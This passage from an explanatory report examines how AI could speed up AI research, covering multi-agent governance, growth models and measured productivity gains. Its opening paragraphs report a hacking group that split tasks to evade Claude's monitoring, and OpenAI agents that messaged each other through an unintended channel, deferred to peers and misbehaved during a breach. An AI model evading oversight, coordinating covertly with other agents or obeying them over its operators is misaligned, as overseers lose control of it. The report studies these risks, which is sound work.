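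People can also exploit the division of labour between AI systems. In 2025 a hacking group used Claude for an espionage campaign by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks, so that neither the agents doing them nor Anthropic's monitoring detected the overall campaign. Drexler's bounded services would be vulnerable to the same tactic, because a service given only its own task cannot determine what the task is for.

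Even training agents for limited roles can backfire. Anderson recounts that during the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another through a channel not meant for that purpose, and some reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing so. OpenAI believes that training them to work under a coordinating agent had made them more willing to defer to other agents. Individual agents also misbehaved, and OpenAI had switched off some of its monitoring, so the breach does not show what well-aligned agents would do.

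Drexler relied on services to check one another, which works best when they make different mistakes. If each reviewer misses one error in ten, three reviewers whose mistakes are independent will all miss only one in a thousand, but three copies of one model that miss the same errors will still miss one in ten. Copies do tend to make similar choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their new code branch the same name. Using models from different developers would help, unless the developers trained them in much the same way.

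Well-behaved agents may also lose business to others, as cautious firms do in Critch's production web. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) compare well-behaved agents to fishing boats that heed a warning about whales and earn nothing, while the boats that ignore it bring in a catch.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose rules for the market in which agents deal with one another, on top of safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring and outside regulation. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Agents would pay for the costs they impose on others, and circuit breakers would slow or halt trading when activity became abnormal. The market would be separate from the open internet and the real financial system, and people would approve anything that left it. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this separation conflicts with the market's purpose,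 since agents are valuable because they affect the real world. They also admit that people could not check outputs at very high volumes.

They also suggest that a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can watch transactions more easily than they can read an opaque model's reasoning. That would be an advantage only if someone had the authority to set rules for the whole network. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks it more likely that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms.

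## Whether automated research speeds itself up: the growth mathematics

A thousand separate services could do research as fast as one agent, so how people organise AI systems does not determine how quickly they would improve AI. Drexler's loop speeds research up, but research also slows down as ideas get harder to find. Economists have a model for weighing these two effects.

### The model

Let A be the level of a technology. For AI software, A usually stands for efficiency, so it doubles when a better algorithm does the same work with half the computing power. Let R be research input, which for most of history has meant the number of people doing research. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, technology improves at the rate

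dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · R^λ,

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make it only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as the technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

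g = k · R^λ · A^(−β).

With a fixed number of researchers, g falls as A rises. If β is 1, for example, each doubling of the technology halves its growth rate. Societies have kept technology growing by adding researchers. The growth rate stays constant only if R^λ grows as fast as A^β, and rearranging that condition gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R.

Economists define the returns to research, r, as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If a field doubles its efficiency every year and its research staff every two years, its r is 2.

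Full automation makes R depend on A. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, C. Whenever efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so R = C × A. The growth rate becomes

g = k · C^λ · A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up as the technology improves if r is above 1, meaning that λ exceeds β, and slows down if r is below 1, even though machines do all the research. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that an explosion might not follow, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

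### How doubling times change

In this model, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 of the time of the last. If the first takes a year, the eleventh takes three months. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is finite:

1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + 0.87³ + … ≈ 7.7 years.

The first doubling takes one year, and all the later ones together take another 6.7. In the model, the technology therefore becomes infinitely good before the eighth year ends. With λ = 0.7, each doubling instead takes about 1.23 times as long as the one before, and the eleventh alone takes eight years.

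A λ of 1.2 keeps the arithmetic simple but is unrealistic, since it means that researchers become more productive as their field gets more crowded. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. A λ of 0.6 within that range also gives an r of 1.2 if β is 0.5. Each doubling then takes 93% as long as the one before, and the whole series lasts about 15 years. So r determines whether research accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply.

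Even with r below 1, change can be very rapid for a while, because automation may suddenly increase research input. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect that soon after AI can do all AI research, automated researchers will outnumber today's leading human researchers by orders of magnitude. Suppose, more modestly, that efficiency has been doubling every year and automation suddenly raises research input tenfold. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, the growth rate jumps fivefold and then declines. Efficiency rises elevenfold in the first year, which would have taken almost three and a half years at the old pace. Growth falls back to its old rate after nearly four years, when efficiency is about 215 times its starting level, compared with 14 times at the old pace. Legislators would therefore have much the same trouble with this loop as with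 one that accelerates.

### Why growth stops short of infinity

Few if any researchers expect A to become infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord lists several things that might limit it. Silicon chips have physical limits, neural networks may have limits too, and training data contain little information about some subjects. A program that wastes half its computing power can at most double its efficiency by eliminating the waste.

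The time needed to develop each system also limits growth. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can never fall below, for example, one day, only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount to A, so A stays finite however large the improvements are.

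In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that leaves out this limit. Automated researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. The time needed to design and manufacture a new chip would have to shrink to nothing for this to happen. Ord thinks a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process would take decades to design, and better methods of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) would take months. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but he expects these quick improvements to run out unless the model itself gets better.

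Suppose, in the example where λ is 1.2, that each new system doubles efficiency and takes at least three months to produce. For almost six years, each doubling takes less time than the last, and efficiency rises about a thousandfold. Growth then stops accelerating but remains far faster than it was at the start, with efficiency doubling every three months, a sixteenfold increase each year, until it nears a ceiling.

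Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, a system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes. Ord notes that METR's time horizon could become infinite in a similar way, which would show that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests but would not show anything about its other abilities.

### Amdahl's law and weak links

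Gwern's limit on decisions that wait for a person's approval is a special case of Amdahl's law. This formula from computer engineering gives the speed-up of a project when machines do a share f of the work s times faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole project goes about 3.6 times faster, which is 1/(0.2 + 0.08). Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only 5 times faster, because the remaining 20% would take people as long as before.

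Jones calls steps like these weak links. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. In an earlier version of the essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that economic growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links may bring risks forward even as they delay benefits, because damage to one link can be very harmful. An AI that excelled only at software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

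Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to the American economy. They find that productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster in tasks done by machines than in tasks done by people. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave, attributes around half of past growth to automation. Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend heavily on how soon the remaining weak links are automated. A critical post, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), quotes a projection from their paper of only 4% higher output by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. In their fastest scenario, according to another critical post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. Its author expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation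 will come earlier. AI research involves far fewer kinds of task than a whole economy, and people do most of them on computers, so its weak links could be automated much sooner.

Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. In practice, researchers can do more of whatever becomes cheap. If code costs almost nothing, they can try fifty versions of an idea instead of spending a week choosing one. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when the mix is fixed and rises as one kind of work can more easily replace another. In a model by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, the greatest possible speed-up when σ is below 1 is

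(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1−σ)).

With f = 0.8 and σ = 0, this gives Amdahl's limit of 5. With σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, it gives about 62. The limit therefore depends more on whether other work can partly replace what people do than on whether people still do a fifth of the work.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI research also needs computers for experiments, and a software loop has to manage with the ones it has. Let K be the computing power available for research and L the research labour, human or automated. With equal weights, a common formula for their combined effect is

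F = [½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Suppose K and L both start at 1 and automation raises L to 100. If σ is 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold, because extra thinking can replace many experiments. If σ is 0.5, research effort does not quite double, and it never will, however much labour increases.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) finds that if σ is above 1, research accelerates under the same condition as before, r > 1. If σ is below 1, research accelerates indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. That seems unlikely, since human researchers alone could then already have caused an explosion.

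Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how laboratories spend their money. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing and firms respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2. Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one firm in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to pay, and firms bought much more of it per researcher, which gives a σ of 2.58. But the leading models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more computing. When they counted experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw computing power, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

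So the same data support an explosion under one assumption and rule it out under the other. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI, that every laboratory in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%. That ratio is nine to one instead of one to three, though the categories may not match exactly.

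Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a laboratory could run more experiments on the same computers. This works if the experiments stay the same size. If the laboratory uses the efficiency gains to train more ambitious models, realistic tests of those models grow too, and the number it can run stays the same.

### Estimates of returns to research

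The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues summarise it as showing that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily. This is evidence that β is above zero, but automated research can still accelerate if λ is larger than β, which is when r is above 1.

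*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) examined five fields of software, including programs that play chess, recognise images and solve logical puzzles. It found r below 1 for chess, the field with the best data. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used computer vision. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for both vision and language models in 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collected several of these figures and added one for the efficiency of running AI models.

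| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | – | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Learning by trial and error | – | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Logical puzzles (SAT solvers) | – | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | – | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| AI software, several measures | – | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |
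| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges extend below it. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI, uses 1.25 as its default. Some of these figures may be too high. The simplest method, which Tadepalli uses, divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Erdil and colleagues found that this method probably overestimates returns for chess substantially.

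A more serious problem is that the data come from a period when laboratories were buying more computers, whereas a software explosion has to work with a fixed number. Tadepalli cites a study in which researchers retrained older AI systems with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of that was independent of scale. The rest came from changes that help more as the amount of computing grows. If progress with fixed computers were as slow as the scale-independent part, dividing its rate by Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff would give an r of only about 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a reading more favourable to the loop, in which laboratories found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected to have more computers, and might find other kinds if they did not.

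### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli also objects to treating AI progress as a single quantity. In Jones's model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Lasting acceleration needs both. Without capability gains, the tasks that still require people limit the pace of research. A laboratory whose AI improves only in capability spreads the same computers over more tasks and gains no extra researchers.

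Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. Judging by the lengths of 96 METR tasks, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people started with a fifth of all research, their share would fall to 8% after one doubling and 3% after another, and Amdahl's limit on the speedup would rise from 5 to 12 and then to 31. People always do some of the research in this model, but research can keep accelerating because their share shrinks quickly enough.

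In the central estimate, returns are 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22), well above the threshold of 1, and 1.07 for efficiency, barely above it. Both were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations, each with different assumptions drawn from the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may be the biggest bottleneck. The speed of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. This may be the model's most useful result, because laboratories could measure that speed and publish it.

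Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and assume an r of about 1. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if one extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than a model Anthropic released in February 2025. Some Anthropic engineers estimate that AI has sped up their own work fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think this is too high, but even if it were right and had all come from those 16 points, each point would have added only about 9% on average (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That average covers more than a year, so the latest points may have added more.

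Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. The post announcing their paper gives about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Both figures are guesses informed by their model. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including the part that came from buying more computers.

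### Software, chips and factories

Forethought, which published both of Davidson's reports, distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion according to how much of the production of AI the loop includes:

- In a software explosion, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods on existing computers.
- In a chip-technology explosion, AI also improves the design of chips and the methods of making them.
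- In a full-production explosion, AI and robots also build the chip factories, the power stations and more robots.

Each addition lets C grow as well as A, which lowers the r that acceleration requires. Suppose every doubling of software efficiency brings c doublings of computing power. The growth rate then varies as A^(λ(1+c)−β), and research accelerates if

r × (1 + c) > 1.

An r of 0.7 is too low for a software explosion. But if each doubling of efficiency also brought half a doubling of computing power, the left side would be 1.05 and research would accelerate.

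Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add that higher output can pay for further research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, find that automating production matters more than automating research. Machines that can build more machines would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research, whereas automating research alone might not have that effect.

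The slower loops are easier to govern in one respect, because governments can see factories and power stations and refuse permission to build them. A software explosion could happen in existing buildings. Eth and Davidson, like Drexler, expect software progress to undermine rules based on hardware, such as safety tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computing.

### Where agents and tools enter the equations

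No variable in these equations represents a goal. R is the amount of research work, and the result is the same whether people, many AI services or one agent do it. r would be unchanged if every system stopped when told to. Time spent waiting for human supervision is part of the 1 − f in Amdahl's law. An agent with its own goals could divert computers to its own projects or sabotage its successors, but the loop could run without either.

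A narrow tool raises f if it takes over a new task, and s if it does an automated task faster. Either way, it raises R once. If a tool triples research input and λ is 0.7, the growth rate roughly doubles, but it falls again as A rises, because the tool stays the same while ideas get harder to find. Theano, the software library that automated the calculation of gradients, was a tool of this kind. Acceleration lasts only if each round of research produces better tools for the next, on enough of the tasks.

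AI that helps with only some of the work can therefore cause a spurt of growth that dies away. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two algorithms that a system must run one after the other. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, overall efficiency is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If the two use equal amounts of computing and AI reduces one's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency doubles and then stops rising until somebody improves the other.

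Acceleration could also last but stay confined to certain fields. AI improves fastest where computers can check its results quickly, as in mathematics and much of programming. Making algorithms more efficient is work of this kind, so AI might keep getting better at it without improving much at tasks whose results take longer to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would not require a system that can do nearly everything, and it would affect people responsible for software security long before it affected people who run hospitals or schools.

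## How much AI has sped up AI research and software work

The growth equations show what would follow from a given speed-up in research, but the speed-up itself has to be measured. Most measurements are of programming, which takes up much of an AI researcher's day and leaves records that are easy to count. The results range from a slowdown to a doubling. They differ partly because the studies timed different things, and a gain on one task can lead to a smaller gain in a finished project or in the progress of a whole field.

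### Experienced programmers with early-2025 tools

The best-controlled experiment contradicted nearly everyone's expectations. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run for METR, with 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

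The coin toss kept the programmers from using AI only on the tasks where they expected it to help. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and the 136 on which they could use AI took 19% longer. That is a speed-up factor of 1/1.19, or 0.84. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been very small. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

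Screen recordings showed that programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them more on the issues they knew best. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and the AI's lack of access to things the programmers knew but had never written down.

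A newcomer to a small project might therefore have gained from the same tools. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 Google engineers do the same complex task and estimated that AI cut the time it took by about 21%, though the confidence interval was large.

The gap between belief and measurement makes surveys less reliable. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research. Its reasons included the small sample and METR's experience that people answer such questions badly.

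### When programmers would no longer work without AI

METR (2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. In it, 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial, did more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These are speed-ups of 1.22 and 1.04 times, but both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

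METR considers the results very weak evidence of how much had changed, because many programmers no longer wanted to be randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Some declined to join the study, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had kept some tasks out of it because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a programmer has ten jobs. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a speed-up of 2.8 times. If the programmer keeps the two long jobs out of a study, the remaining jobs take 16 hours either way, and the study shows no speed-up.

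METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Measuring how long tasks took became harder too, because programmers worked on other things while their agents ran. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger than it measured, and is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to predefined tasks. The more useful AI becomes, the fewer people will agree to work without it, so the evidence from 2026 comes mostly from companies' own records. These cover far more work but don't randomly assign which tasks are done with AI.

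### OpenAI's records

OpenAI has published two reports on its own researchers. The September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), calculated that by mid-August agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. But these figures measure how much people use AI, and agents may run all night without producing anything useful.

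OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), from November, estimates how often agents finish a task without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

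A success rate is not itself a speed-up, but a simple calculation connects the two. Suppose a task takes a person T hours by hand. Giving it to an agent and checking the result takes c hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person does the whole task by hand if it fails. Then

speed-up = T / (c + (1 − p)T).

If T is three hours and c is half an hour, raising the success rate from 23% to 46% increases the speed-up from 1.07 to 1.42. At the 79% rate for watching training runs, the speed-up would be 2.65. But if setting up and checking took an hour and a half, using an agent that succeeded 46% of the time would take slightly longer than working without it. The programmers in Becker and colleagues' study may have been in roughly this position, since they threw away most of what the AI suggested.

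OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one human intervention.

The number of experiments researchers run is a closer measure of research progress. OpenAI reported in September that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, although its computing power had also grown. Grendel1209 (2026), a LessWrong user, noticed in the November charts that code per contributor had risen about eightfold while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This is one reader's interpretation of a chart, but we would expect this pattern if writing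 code were no longer the main bottleneck. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

The researchers value the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey in which the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to them. If a team's output were proportional to its staff, this would imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times. But the figure relies on respondents' opinions of AI's usefulness, which METR's programmers misjudged. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra, a model from earlier in 2026, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

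### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the only outside assessment of a leading laboratory's pace. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it inside the company from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

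The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

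Factors other than AI, such as more computing power or staff, can also raise the pace. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the separate effects add together, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, since 80% of the total increase of 0.9 is about 0.7. METR calls the 80% estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's pace without AI could not be observed.

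Outsiders cannot check the reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. A government that relied on the public version would not have known that the estimate was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use that July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's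 own early-warning threshold.

### Research with a score and research without one

Some research already goes better without people if a computer can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy, all of which public benchmarks measure. The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce each fault while preserving the model's general ability. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

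For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same benchmarks. Their methods did worse than the agents' best, and giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't help. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers had only one attempt, while the agents were judged on their best results. A laboratory would probably use the agents this way, though, since it can tolerate many failed attempts if it can use a benchmark to find the successful one.

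Models' ability to choose what to try is harder to measure. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Small differences between models mean little, because with only 92 pairs a model that guessed would typically score within about five percentage points of 50%. Still, newer models had not improved on this test, though they had improved greatly at research tasks with clear goals.

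*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested judgement on a much larger scale. Six language models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the study compared with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models picked similar topics and methods but rarely arrived at the specific approaches that people pursued. This comparison counts even a brilliant idea as a miss if nobody else had it, but experts who reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them also rated the ones with no human counterpart lowest. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so a busy reader might well overrate them.

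Alignment research depends heavily on this kind of judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI agents doing this research could produce a convincing case that a new system is safe, with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, and developers would then be confident in a system they had failed to align. If AI speeds up the measurable part of research without improving judgement, such cases could multiply faster than anyone can evaluate them.

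### Systems that improve what AI runs on

A limited system can also improve AI without taking part in most of the research. The clearest example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a person supplies a program and a way to score it. Language models then suggest changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The method works only where a computer can do the scoring, and a person decides what the score measures.

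AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It also sped up a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%. (A kernel is a small program that repeats a basic calculation, such as multiplying matrices, many times.) This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so by Amdahl's law the kernel must have accounted for only about a twentieth of that time. Google's engineers also accepted a simplified arithmetic circuit that AlphaEvolve suggested for a future AI chip.

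This is a real loop, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and helped to train later versions of it. But doubling efficiency takes about 70 separate gains of 1%, and the easiest ones presumably come first. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said each turn of the loop took months. The engineers probably benefited more directly, since kernel work that had taken them months now took days.

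Google had earlier used AI to arrange the components on its chips. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that their system took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those that could take human engineers months. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues disputed this in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), finding that older methods and commercial software generally did better. The Google team replied that Cheng's group had not trained the system properly before testing it. Even if Google is right, layout is only one stage in making a chip, and a better layout does not speed up manufacturing.

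### From more code to more software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a company's output. It covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm and their 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before accepting. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests.

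The firm reached its target in the tenth month, when developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. But that rise includes the effects of everything else that changed at the firm. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold speed-up. Two stricter methods gave only about 1.14 and 1.18, neither statistically significant at the usual level. They think those methods understate an effect that grows with practice, and in another analysis output had doubled after nine months of use.

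The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. AI use raised output by 44% in newer code but by only 12% in code from before 2022, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI did badly on large, old projects. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose twentyfold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold.

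A pull request has no value until it becomes part of a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan published in September 2026, reported that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, or 2.8-fold, but software releases rose by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Assuming that releases depend only on working time, a 2.8-fold speed-up in coding would produce 30% more releases if coding made up about 36% of the work. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, testing it and dealing with users. Downloads depend on how much software people want, which coding tools don't directly change.

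### Tasks, projects and the field

The table puts these results on a common scale, where a figure below 1 means a slowdown. Only the task figures compare how long work takes with and without AI. The project figures mostly compare output. The field figures compare the pace of progress with an earlier period, so they also include the effects of causes other than AI.

| Level | What the study measured | Speed-up | Source |
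|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Real jobs in large open-source projects, early 2025 | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) | Becker and colleagues |
| Task | Some of the same programmers, newer tools | 1.22 (0.92–1.61) | METR |
| Task | Newly recruited programmers, newer tools | 1.04 (0.92–1.18) | METR |
| Task | One set task at Google, 2024 | about 1.27 | Paradis and colleagues |
| Project | Pull requests per developer at one firm | 1.46 | He and colleagues |
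| Project | Software releases | 1.3 | Demirer, Musolff and Yang |
| Project | Training Gemini, after one faster kernel | 1.01 | Novikov and colleagues |
| Field | Benchmark progress at Anthropic alone | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | METR |
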